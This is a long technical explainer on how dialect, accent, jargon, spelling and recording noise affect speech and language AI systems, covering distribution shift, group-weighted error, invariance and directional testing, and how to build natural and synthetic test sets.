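# Variation in real-world AI inputs: dialect, accent, jargon, spelling and noise, and how to decide what a system should handle

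## How real inputs vary and why trained systems fail on them

Most AI systems that take speech or text as input learn their task from examples. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, learns from recordings paired with transcripts. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text. In use, both receive input that expresses the same content as the examples in a different accent or spelling, or through a worse microphone. These differences are called input variation. A system that does very well on the input its developers collected can do badly on the input it receives in use, and how badly often depends on who is speaking or writing.

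### What varies

Accent is variation in pronunciation. Many Americans pronounce *pen* and *pin* alike, so a recogniser may write "pin" when the speaker meant *pen*. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples from recordings of speakers in Washington State: "cot" for *caught*, and "tess" for *test*, where the speaker dropped the last consonant.

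A dialect differs from the standard in grammar and vocabulary as well. Speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans use, can leave out *is* or *are*, as in "She happy" (Mojarad and Tang, 2026, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*). Speakers of colloquial German can say *Kafka seine Werke* ("Kafka his works") instead of the standard *Kafkas Werke*. In *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024) wrote 18 rules that turn standard German sentences into colloquial ones. Three of these rules changed a request to play a song by Eddie Vinson into, roughly, "do play the song by the Vinson Eddie". The assistant software classified this as a search for a creative work and labelled part of the singer's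 name as a contact.

Dialect vocabulary can be even further from the standard. "Potato" is *Kartoffel* in Standard German but *Grumbier* in the Saarbrücken dialect that *Saar-Voice* (2026) documents. Slang and new words spread by age group and change within a few years. A teenager who calls a film *mid* means that it is mediocre. Jargon and abbreviations are specific to an occupation. In a nurse's notes on a patient, "SOB" means shortness of breath.

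Spelling conventions differ between countries (*colour*, *color*), and some varieties have no fixed spelling. In Alemannic German, *Schtadt*, *Schtatt* and *Sdadd* are all correct ways to write "city", according to *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024). Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variation is the Norm* that Luxembourgish has an official orthography, but that schools do not teach it systematically and few people know the rules. A typing error, such as "refudn" for *refund*, is different because the writer knows the correct spelling.

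Some people also code-switch, moving between two languages or varieties within a conversation or sentence, as in "Ponme una alarma for six tomorrow". People also word their requests in different styles. One person says "alarm, six" and another says "I really need to be up by six, could you make sure of that?" In *Distributionally Robust Finetuning BERT for Covariate Drift in Spoken Language Understanding*, Broscheit, Do and Gaspers (2022) separate what users request from how they request it. They regrouped existing collections of voice-assistant requests so that the test portion held phrasings, or names of songs and artists, that were missing from the training portion. Although no sentence was artificial, a language-understanding model of a type that was standard at the time lost up to five percentage points.

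Speech input also varies with how it is recorded. A microphone across the kitchen picks up the television and echoes from the walls that a headset does not. A traditional phone line removes most sound above about 3,400 hertz, including much of what distinguishes *s* from *f*, and heavy audio compression can remove more detail.

### Why the same people meet the errors

Little of this variation is random. Sociolinguists use the term "orderly heterogeneity" for the principle that social and contextual factors structure the variation in a language, and *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) applies it to dialect in New Zealand. In sentences such as "She happy", AAE speakers omit *is* and *are* but not *was* or *were*, and only where mainstream English would allow a contraction such as *she's*. Speakers of many varieties of English, including the standard, drop final consonants more often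 before another consonant than before a vowel, though the rates differ between varieties.

According to Lutgen and colleagues, such patterns form because people adjust their speech and writing to those they deal with most. A couple therefore develops private expressions, a region a dialect, and a state a standard language. Input varies by region and social group as a result, and it also varies by generation. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that the sounds a Dutch recogniser most often got wrong differed between children, teenagers and older adults. Its errors also varied with region and non-native accent. For example, it transcribed *zullen* ("will") as "sullen".

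Whether people know the official spelling of Luxembourgish depends on their schooling, and whether they write "SOB" for "shortness of breath" depends on their occupation. Disability can also alter someone's speech for years, as with a stammer or the effects of a stroke. Even the device and background noise are fairly stable, since people tend to keep using the same phone in the same noisy flat.

If a telephone system failed on one call in ten purely by chance, only one caller in ten thousand would have four failures in a row, but a caller whose accent the system cannot process may fail every time. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) reports that a doctor's automated receptionist could not understand one South Yorkshire patient's answers on four separate calls. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* relays a similar finding about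 speech impediments, which the developer disputes.

Some variation is closer to random, such as the noise of a passing lorry or a slip of the thumb. *Saar-Voice* notes that dialect writers may spell the same word two ways in one text. But typing errors are not entirely random, because they are more frequent among people with dyslexia or a tremor.

### How a system takes in speech and text

A speech recogniser receives the microphone signal as a series of measurements, commonly 16,000 a second. Many recognisers then cut the series into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and compute each slice's energy in several dozen frequency bands (engineers call these values log-mel features). Both a different vowel and an echoing room change the numbers.

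What happens next depends on the design. Mojarad and Tang compare three:

- A hybrid system keeps its parts separate. An acoustic model scores which speech sounds the slices probably contain, a dictionary lists how each word can sound, and a language model scores which words tend to follow one another. If the dictionary has only the full form of *test*, then "tes" must match some other entry or match *test* poorly.
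- wav2vec 2.0 first learns general patterns from untranscribed audio and then learns to map sound directly to letters. Developers often run it with no language model at all, so nothing corrects an improbable string of letters.
- Whisper, from OpenAI, generates the transcript piece by piece. Each piece depends on the audio and also on the text so far.

Context usually helps a recogniser, since the rest of a sentence can show whether a speaker meant *pen* or *pin*. But it can cause errors when the recogniser learned its word patterns from people whose grammar differs from the speaker's. In AAE, *be comin'* describes something that happens habitually. A recogniser may write "became", which changes the tense and the meaning, and that error can then cause it to get the next word wrong.

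A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A misspelling often breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and uses the whole sequence to compute how probable each possible next token is. It learns these probabilities from its training text, so it has less evidence about what usually follows a phrasing that was rare in that text. In many voice products, a speech recogniser passes its transcript, including any errors, to a language model. A speech language model takes the audio directly, but it still depends on which voices were in its training data.

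### Distribution shift

The technical name for the mismatch is distribution shift. Call an input *x* and the right output for it *y*. The training data have a distribution P(*x*, *y*), which gives how often each pairing of input and output occurs, and so does the material that the system meets in use. Distribution shift means that these two distributions differ. The distribution is also a product of two parts:

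P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

The first part is how common an input is, and the second is how likely each output is to be right for that input. Either can change.

In covariate shift, which Broscheit and colleagues call covariate drift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The inputs look different, but the correct output for each is unchanged. A request for a refund is still a request for a refund in Luxembourgish with unofficial spelling. Lutgen and colleagues measured how much such a change can affect performance. They took sentences in the official orthography and swapped in variants that users of a spell-checking website had typed, which left the correct answers the same. In the data for one task, recognising what a user wants, this altered 78% of the words but only 14% of the characters. A Luxembourgish language model trained on the official spelling scored 57.97 out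 of 100 on the original sentences and 46.48 on the respelled ones.

Recording conditions alone can make speech recognisers perform poorly. For the VOiCES dataset, existing audiobook recordings were played in real rooms and recorded again through various microphones, with and without background noise, so the words and voices stayed the same. Berkowitz reports in *Distribution Shift and Audio Data* that recognisers trained on the original recordings did not carry over well to the new ones, even where no noise had been added.

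Training fits a system only to the inputs in its training data. On other inputs the system extrapolates, so it can fail even when the right answer has not changed. For example, a spam filter trained on spam containing the word "money" may later receive spam that uses "cheap" instead. Whether it catches the new messages depends on whether it learned general features of spam or just the one word.

In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input calls for a different output. "MS" in the notes of a neurology clinic usually means multiple sclerosis. In a cardiology clinic it may well mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Training on more neurology notes would not help the system interpret "MS" in cardiology notes, and might lead to more errors there. The system needs information about which clinic the note came from.

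Covariate shift and concept shift are easy to tell apart in theory but harder to tell apart in speech. An accent looks like covariate shift, because the same words are pronounced differently. But for speakers who merge *pen* and *pin*, the same sound can mean either word, while for other speakers it means only *pin*. That is concept shift if the input is the isolated sound, but a full sentence, such as "lend me a pen to sign this", removes most of the ambiguity. The classification therefore depends partly on how much context counts as input. Scott and colleagues had their speakers read words inside the frame "write ___ today", which gives a recogniser almost no useful context.

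Much of the mismatch arises before training starts. According to figures cited by Mojarad and Tang, AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. Common quality filters also remove it more often than mainstream American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which examined 16 automated filters, describes AAE as underrepresented and misrepresented in such collections. Mojarad and Tang had a similar problem with speech. They first tried a recogniser trained on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, but its output on conversational AAE was too poor to use.

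The usual tests may not expose these failures. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that standard speech benchmarks always include mainstream US English, often out of proportion, and leave many other varieties of English at the margin. Users' behavior can also hide the failures. When a voice assistant fails, people rephrase until something works, as Broscheit and colleagues point out, so the logs fill up with phrasings the system could already process, and retraining on them reinforces the old distribution.

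### Group shares and the average

Sometimes the only thing that changes is who uses the system. Each group goes on speaking as it did in the training data, and the system's error on each group stays put, but the groups' shares of the traffic move. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, call this subpopulation shift and write the overall error as a weighted sum:

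overall error = Σ (share of group × error on group)

Suppose a system has a 5% error rate on one group of users and a 15% error rate on another. If the first group makes 95% of the requests, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15% = 5.5%. If the same system is installed in a town where each group makes half the requests, the overall error rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%, even though the rate for each group is the same as before.

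With two groups, the change in overall error is the change in the second group's share times the gap between the two error rates, here 0.45 × 10 percentage points, or 4.5 points. With more groups, the change likewise depends on how far the shares move, how far apart the error rates are, and whether the growing groups are the ones with high error, as *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) sets out. If the groups' error rates are equal, changes in their shares don't affect the average.

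Asiaee and Aryan's own example is a health risk model trained on data from academic medical centres. A minority group makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the population in the region where the model is used. With the error rates above, the developers would expect an overall error rate of 6% and get 8%.

The formula also helps explain why the gap arises in training. Ordinary training lowers the average error over the training data. In the 95/5 mix, cutting the second group's error from 15% to 5%, which removes its whole disadvantage, lowers the average by half a percentage point. Cutting the first group's error from 5% to about 4.5% does the same. A team that watches only the average has no reason to prefer helping the smaller group, and helping the larger group may well be cheaper, since its data are easier to get.

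Each group's share must be counted in the same unit as the error. If the error is measured per call, the shares must be of calls rather than callers, because a group that makes up 5% of callers but has to ring three times as often as everyone else makes nearly 14% of calls. If the error is word error rate, which counts wrong words against words spoken, the shares must be of words spoken.

*ProME* (2026) argues for looking at the weakest group, because average accuracy hides failures on rare groups. Worst-group performance is a system's score on the group it serves least well. In both versions of the example, that score is a 15% error rate, whatever the mix of groups.

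## Deciding which differences should change the output

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. If a speaker pronounces "test" as "tes" and the transcript has "test", most people would call the transcript correct. If an AAE speaker says "she be working" and the transcript has "she is working", the transcript is wrong, because "she be working" means that she usually works. Someone who does not speak AAE may miss that error. A designer therefore has to decide what the system should do with each kind of difference before measuring its error rate.

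### Ignore, interpret or preserve

The system can ignore a difference and give the output it would have given without it. It can interpret the difference, because the difference carries meaning that the output should reflect. Or it can preserve the difference by carrying it over into the output. The right choice depends on the task:

| Difference | Ignore | Interpret | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
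| Dropped final consonant ("tes") | Ordinary transcript | Pronunciation tutor | Phonetic transcript for a linguist |
| Misspelling | Search engine | Spelling test | Copy of a letter used as evidence |
| "Um" and false starts | Meeting notes | Fluency assessment | Verbatim record |
| British spelling | Search engine | Guessing the writer's date format | Editing a British author's text |

One product may need several of these. A voice-notes app that transcribes a message and sets a reminder from it should keep the speaker's grammar in the transcript and interpret it correctly when setting the reminder.

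People who transcribe speech by hand routinely make such choices. In the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews with AAE speakers, transcribers write "test" however the speaker pronounced it but omit *is* where the speaker omitted it, as Mojarad and Tang explain. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents an open-source recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, similarly instructs transcribers to keep grammatical mistakes and false starts but write "FBI" rather than "eff bee eye". *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) makes the choice a setting, so one recogniser can produce either a verbatim transcript with every "um" or an "intended" transcript without them.

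The right output also depends on who or what reads the transcript. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) separates voice commands, which software processes further, from voicemail and meeting transcripts, which people read. Software needs varied wordings converted to a standard form. Human readers do not need this, and standardising removes social meaning that speakers convey through word choice.

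Where a dialect has no standard spelling, even a careful transcript can differ from the reference. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) therefore gives each dialect recording two references, one in dialect and one in Standard German, and counts "different but valid" words separately from errors. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (2026) separates transcription from the task of turning spoken Chinese dialects into written Mandarin.

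The choice of which differences to count as errors can change which system looks best. In the *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), human judges scored dialect transcripts strictly, accepting only entirely correct content, and leniently, accepting other wording with the same meaning. Hy ASR 3.0 beat both competitors on the strict score but was one percentage point behind one of them, FunASR Flash, on the lenient score.

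### Turning the decision into a test

Call the system *f*, an input *x*, and a change to the input *T*, such as respelling a word. If the system should ignore the change, the requirement is

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Let *f* be the system, *x* the original input and *T* a change to that input. If the system should ignore the change, the output should stay the same, so *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). This property is called invariance. If the system should interpret the change, *f*(*T*(*x*)) should differ from *f*(*x*) in a way that the designer states in advance. If it should preserve the change, *f*(*T*(*x*)) should equal *T*′(*f*(*x*)), where *T*′ is the matching change in the output. For example, if *colour* replaces *color* in a draft, the same replacement should appear in the proofread version, and nothing else should differ. Systems can fail to preserve a change even when a user explicitly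 asks them to. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT often reverts to American norms when someone asks it to keep British English.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a widely known testing method built around these ideas. The tester lists the capabilities a task needs, such as coping with typing errors or understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction.

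"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" includes tests that use tweets about airlines to check programs that rate a text as positive, neutral or negative. An invariance test swapped two neighbouring letters, turning "thanks" into "thakns". A program failed if its rating changed and the probability behind the rating moved by more than 0.1. Failure rates ranged from 3.8% to 10.4% across three commercial services and two research models. A directional test added a phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet, which should not make the rating more positive. Google's service failed this test 34.6% of the time.

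In a second task, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, the same edit can belong in either kind of test. Replacing a person's name in both questions should leave the answer unchanged, but replacing it in only one means the questions are no longer duplicates. The language model BERT failed the first test 11.8% of the time and the second 35.1%. These systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the rates are out of date, but the test design still applies.

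Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so nobody has to label the right answer. But an invariance test cannot detect a mistake that appears in both outputs. A program that rates every tweet as neutral would pass every invariance test. Each invariance test therefore needs a directional test or some examples with known answers alongside it.

Listing the differences beforehand seems to help testers too. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model. On average, testers without guidance covered 3.2 capabilities and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given only a short description of the capabilities covered 7.5 capabilities and found 5.5 such bugs.

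### Habitual *be*

In AAE, an unchanging *be* can show that something happens regularly. The entry *Value Only habitual function* in APiCS Online, an atlas of language structures, translates "She be telling people she eight" as "She is always telling people she is eight". Mainstream English needs an extra word such as *usually* or *always* to express this.

In African American English (AAE), "she working" leaves out *is*, so a program that changes it to "she is working" keeps the meaning. Changing "she be working" to "she is working" loses meaning, because *be* marks the action as habitual. A designer therefore has to decide how to handle AAE grammar feature by feature.

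Not every unchanging *be* is habitual, either. *Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation* (Previlon, Rozet and colleagues, 2024) gives examples that refer to the future ("It be October 15th before we can move in") or add emphasis ("New Haven be lit"). These have the same grammatical structure as the habitual form, so only the meaning of the sentence distinguishes them.

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how often Google Cloud Speech and the open-source DeepSpeech correctly recognised habitual *be*, using recordings of 376 habitual and 2,974 other uses of *be* from CORAAL. Google recognised 72% of the other uses but only 33% of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech recognised 39% and 8% respectively. The difference remained after they accounted for background noise, speaking speed and errors in the surrounding words.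 When Google received the speaker's whole turn instead of a single utterance, its accuracy rose to 77% for the other uses and fell to 29% for habitual *be*.

In Martin and Tang's example of a likely error, a system transcribes "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which turns a habit into a plan. Word error rate (WER) barely reflects this change in meaning. One word in seven is wrong, so the WER is 14%, the same as if the system had written "the office" for "my office".

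Overall accuracy can also hide the problem, because habitual *be* is rare. Of the 5,133 uses of *be* in CORAAL that Santiago, Martin and colleagues had labelled by hand in *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English* (2022), only 477 were habitual. A program that never recognised the habitual meaning would still label 91% of them correctly.

Newer language models are much better at spotting habitual *be* in writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 CORAAL excerpts, running Gemini both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All three set-ups found every excerpt with habitual *be*, but there were at most 14 of them, and the models were given accurate human transcripts and a definition of the feature. In a voice product, the recogniser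 may already have changed the habitual *be* to "I'll be". A model that spots a feature may also fail to keep its meaning. The paper cites earlier work by Deas and colleagues in which language models routinely lost the meaning and tone of AAE text when converting it to mainstream English.

A directional test is easy to write for a calendar assistant. "I be in my office by 7:30" should produce a recurring entry, and "I'll be in my office by 7:30" should produce a single entry.

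A chatbot can preserve dialect in a user's own words without imitating it in its replies. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked the models to continue the interviews, between 5.0% and 7.5% of the generated turns contained at least one of five features of African American English (AAE), compared with 14% of the real turns. Whether this difference is a fault depends on the product. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used.

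### A clinical abbreviation and a date

The abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis in one clinic and mitral stenosis in another. On a drug order, it can mean morphine sulfate, an opioid, or magnesium sulfate, which doctors give for quite different reasons.

A program that searches neurology records should treat "MS" and "multiple sclerosis" as the same, which an invariance test can check. A program that fills in a diagnosis code has to interpret "MS" using the clinic and the rest of the note. A directional test for this program keeps the letters the same and changes the clinic, which should change the code. A program that tidies up notes for another hospital should usually leave "MS" alone unless the context makes the meaning clear, because if it writes out the wrong term, the next doctor has no sign that the original was ambiguous.

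The date 03/04 is 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. Suppose British users type dates into a form that expects the American order. On 12 days of the year, such as 04/04, the two readings agree. On 221 days the day number is above 12, so the form can reject the date. On the remaining 132 days it accepts a wrong date without warning. Testing with a date such as 25/04 would miss this more serious failure.

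The user's country usually suggests whether "03/04" means 3 April or 4 March, but an American may be filling in the form from London. When booking an appointment, the system can show "3 April" and ask the user to confirm. When transcribing a scanned document, it should keep "03/04" as written.

### How much change people tolerate

Even when a system should ignore a kind of difference, there is a limit to how much of it the system can be expected to handle. Nobody expects a recogniser to transcribe speech that a passing train has drowned out. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose setting the limit by experiment: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's.

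They tested eight changes to photographs, including frost, blur and altered contrast. Their method had four steps:

1. They scored how much each change degraded the visible quality of an image, from 0 (no visible loss) to almost 1, using an existing measure of perceived quality.
2. About 2,000 people saw original and changed images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car".
3. For each kind of change, they found the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost this was 0.84, and for altered colours 0.48.
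4. They required a program's accuracy on images changed up to that limit to be at least as high as its accuracy on the originals.

A second requirement is that the program's answers stay the same, which is a form of invariance and can be checked without correct labels. Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some fell only slightly short. With added visual noise, the accuracy of one common model, ResNet50, fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. The largest drop, under altered contrast, was from 99.4% to 91.3%.

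The limits held when the researchers recalculated them from subsets of the same image collection. They did not carry over to a second collection with much lower resolution, where the limit for frost was 0.61. The accuracy requirement compares a program's accuracy on changed images only with its own accuracy before the change. In a small worked example, ResNet50 met the requirement by getting a third of the images right both before and after a change in brightness. A team that uses the method therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well.

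The method should carry over fairly directly to speech with background noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise, could replace the image score. Researchers would play sentences at lower and lower ratios, find where listeners' transcripts become significantly worse, and require the recogniser to maintain its accuracy down to that point. Traffic, background talk and echo would need separate limits, as frost and blur did.

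Accent and dialect are harder. AAE is not a degraded version of mainstream English in the way that a noisy recording is a degraded version of a clean one, so there is no original to compare it with and no scale from mild to severe. The result would also depend heavily on who was listening. Language Jones' *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* (2018) lists features of AAE that non-speakers misunderstand, and De Timmerman and colleagues cite research showing that even court reporters transcribe AAE far less accurately than their certification requires. If listeners like these set the standard, a recogniser that turns "I be" into "I'll be" could pass.

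People who speak the same variety should set the standard for what someone said, and nurses should set the standard for a nurse's note. These standards can be very demanding. The husband of a woman who has had a stroke may understand speech that hardly anyone else can follow, and perhaps no current recogniser can match him. Hu and colleagues considered the objection that human performance is too high a bar, but kept human performance as the standard to make the comparison fair. A team can use expert listeners to decide what is correct, and decide separately how close its product must come to that standard.

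Even expert listeners can disagree about how a word was pronounced. Mojarad and Tang had two annotators judge whether speakers had fully pronounced or reduced the final consonants in 2,714 words. The annotators agreed on only 60% of them, not much more than chance would produce. This disagreement doesn't matter for an ordinary transcript, which would read "test" whether or not the speaker reduced the final consonants. But a pronunciation tutor that marked learners down for reducing them would have no reliable standard to apply.

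### When a model ignores too much

Training a system to ignore differences can make it ignore ones that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied programs that other researchers had trained to read handwritten digits and to give the same answer when an image changed only slightly. Ignoring small changes was meant to stop attackers from fooling the programs, but the problem can arise without an attacker.

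One digit-reading program was trained to ignore small changes to an image, meaning that no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its developers proved that it would read at least 87% of the test images correctly under any such change. Tramèr and colleagues then edited 50 images by hand, within this limit, to look like different digits, and asked people what they saw. The program agreed with people on 12% of these images. On 100 images that an algorithm had edited less successfully, it agreed with people on 63%, but it gave the original digit for 96%. Programs trained to ignore larger changes agreed with people less often, and an ordinary program without this training agreed with them more often than any of the specially trained ones.

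The proof was mathematically correct. The mistake was to assume that every change within the limit leaves the digit the same.

That part of the finding also applies to language, because it is a matter of logic. If a designer makes a system ignore a set of changes, and one of them alters the right answer, the system will be wrong either before or after that change. Counting changed letters cannot separate the harmless changes from the rest. *Organised* and *organized* differ by one letter, and so do *now* and *not*. Even CheckList's letter swap can turn *trial* into *trail*, so someone has to check the variants a program generates.

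Normalisation, which rewrites different forms into one standard form, carries the same risk. If a first step rewrites "she be working" as "she is working", the text passed to later steps no longer shows which one the person used. Previlon and colleagues note that research on AAE has often removed or neutralised its grammar in this way.

The image results cannot show how often excessive invariance occurs in language systems. Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because no one had achieved such strong invariance on any other images, and they offered examples rather than measurements for photographs. They also edited their images specifically to expose the problem. Language models sometimes ignore changes that matter. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, BERT failed to distinguish pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" 98% of the time.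 But nobody had trained BERT to be invariant to that change, so the result is not evidence that invariance training caused the failures.

As a partial remedy, Tramèr and colleagues also added training images that they had slightly rotated or shifted without changing the digit. The programs' answers then matched people's more often, although the programs trained to ignore large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary one. The equivalent for language would be to train on specific differences that someone has judged harmless, such as *colour* and *color*, instead of on random letter changes. The tests should also include similar-looking changes that do matter. For example, a pharmacy system that accepts "miligrams" for *milligrams* should still give a different dose when "fifteen" becomes "fifty".

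## Building and scoring a test of input variation

Once a team has decided how a system should treat each kind of difference, it needs test inputs that contain those differences as users actually produce them.

### Finding out who the users are

If the system is already in service, the team should start with its logs. The most useful entries are those that suggest trouble, such as calls that end halfway, requests repeated in other words, and callers asking for a person. When someone tries several times, the team should keep the first attempt as well as the one that worked.

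Logs leave out people who gave up on the system. Suppose 12% of a doctor's patients speak mainly Polish at home, but only 3% of the patients who complete a call to the automated receptionist do. The missing Polish speakers may be going to the front desk, asking a relative to ring, or not seeking care at all. The logs cannot show which, and without the patient list nobody would know they were missing. A survey can help if it reaches people outside the system, such as through a paper form in the waiting room. It should cover which languages and varieties people use, what device they call from, and where they usually are when they call. A few recordings made in those places will show how loud the background noise is.

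This gives the team a list of groups and conditions, with a rough share of use for each. The test should include similar numbers of speakers from each group rather than copy those shares. In a proportional sample of 200 speakers, a group that makes up 3% of users would have six, too few to measure its error rate reliably. The team can then calculate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of use.

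### Collecting natural samples

Natural variation comes from real users, and synthetic variation comes from a program or model. How a team asks for natural samples affects which kinds of variation they contain. People who read a script aloud supply their own accent but the scriptwriter's grammar. If they instead answer a prompt such as "You can't make Tuesday's appointment. What would you say?", they supply their own wording as well.

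The recording setting matters too. *Overview Of The 2023 Icassp Sp Clarity Challenge* (2023) describes a contest to make speech clearer for hearing-aid users. Several entries clearly beat the baseline on simulated noisy speech, but their advantage was much smaller on recordings from a real room. The organisers had not established why, but one difference they list is that people speak differently to a distant microphone than to a close one in a studio.

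Wikipedia's edit histories are a convenient source of real misspellings because they show both the error and its correction. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) draws on a collection of more than 40,000. Few of them are in proper names, though, which a booking or delivery system has to get right.

Contributors should know what their samples are for, who will hear or read them, and how to withdraw them. The terms they agree to also affect who can check the results later. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, used Korean dialect conversations under a licence that allows researchers to release models trained on the conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Han therefore published coded identifiers and the scoring program, so that anyone with a licensed copy can rebuild the same 1,000 test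 items.

The label for a speaker's variety should come from the speaker, not from a surname, a postcode or a listener's guess. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) checked these labels with a short quiz. After naming their own dialect of English, people judged whether particular sentences were acceptable in it. Each question tested the grammatical feature that best divided the remaining candidate dialects, so the quiz averaged only nine questions. Such a quiz catches careless answers, but it can also exclude genuine speakers whose usage differs from the published descriptions.

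Each sample also needs a speaker code and a note of the device and place. The speaker code matters most for the statistics.

### Generating synthetic samples

Natural samples are often scarce for the groups that matter most. A team can fill some of the gaps by using generators to alter standard inputs whose right answers it already knows.

**Dialect rules.** Multi-VALUE, the tool that Ziems and colleagues built, rewrites standard American English into approximations of 50 other dialects. It has rules for 189 grammatical features from eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists have recorded how common each feature is in each variety of English. It works as follows:

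1. A parser labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence.
2. For each feature of the chosen dialect, a rule looks for the construction that the feature affects.
3. If the construction is there, the rule changes it with a probability based on the atlas: 100% for features that are obligatory in the dialect, 60% for those that are neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for rare ones, and 0% for those that are absent or undocumented.
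4. The next rule works on the changed sentence.

One rule produces a passive with *give*, which is common in colloquial Singapore English. The person affected comes first, then *give*, then whoever did it, then the plain form of the verb. "John was scolded by his boss" becomes "John give his boss scold".

Ziems and colleagues asked 72 people to judge conversions into their own dialects. Of the 92 rules that received enough judgements, 74 were right more than 95% of the time and none was right less than 81% of the time. Whole questions were correct less often because many contained several changes. Only 66.1% of the converted Indian English questions were free of errors, against 82.7% for Chicano English, which differs less from the standard. A question with eight changes, each right 95% of the time, would be free of errors about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The judges included 29 speakers of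 Chicano English but only one of urban AAE.

The rules do not cover vocabulary. They also follow the spelling linguists use to transcribe speech, which may differ from how speakers of the dialect write.

**Typing errors.** Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, present MULTYPO, which imitates slips on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. The user sets an error rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of errors. For each error, it does the following:

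1. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word.
2. It picks a position in the word, favouring later letters.
3. It replaces the letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops the letter, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.
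4. It halves that word's chance of being picked again.

The program doesn't change numbers, whether they are written as digits or words. Zhao and colleagues accept that this is slightly unrealistic, but it keeps the original answer to a sum correct.

To see whether the errors looked real, Zhao and colleagues showed people 15 sentences from MULTYPO and 15 from a program that made the same four kinds of change without regard to the keyboard. English readers judged an average of 10.0 of the MULTYPO sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. In Arabic there was no significant difference. Language models also performed better on text with MULTYPO's errors than on text with the other program's. The researchers suggest that the models' training text contained errors like MULTYPO's. A test with purely random errors may therefore make a model look worse than it would be in use.

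**Background noise.** Engineers express the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of speech / power of noise)

At 0 dB the two are equally powerful, and at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power. To mix a recording of noise *d* into clean speech *x* at a chosen SNR, a program multiplies the noise by a factor α and adds the two together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SQuTR*, a test of spoken search queries, give the formula:

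*y* = *x* + α*d*, where α = (RMS(*x*) / RMS(*d*)) × 10^(−SNR/20)

RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of a signal's average power. Multiplying the noise by α multiplies its power by α², so the SNR of the mixture is 20 × log₁₀(RMS(*x*) / (α × RMS(*d*))). Solving for α gives the formula. For example, suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.10, the noise has an RMS of 0.05, and the target SNR is 10 dB. Then α = 2 × 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.63. The scaled noise has an RMS of about 0.032, so its power is a tenth of the speech's.

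Silence at the start and end of a recording lowers the average power of the speech, so Li and colleagues trim it before measuring. If half of a recording were silent and nobody trimmed it, the added noise would be 3 dB quieter than labeled. Adding noise to speech can also produce values too large for the audio file to store, which distorts the sound. Turning down the whole mixture avoids this without changing the SNR.

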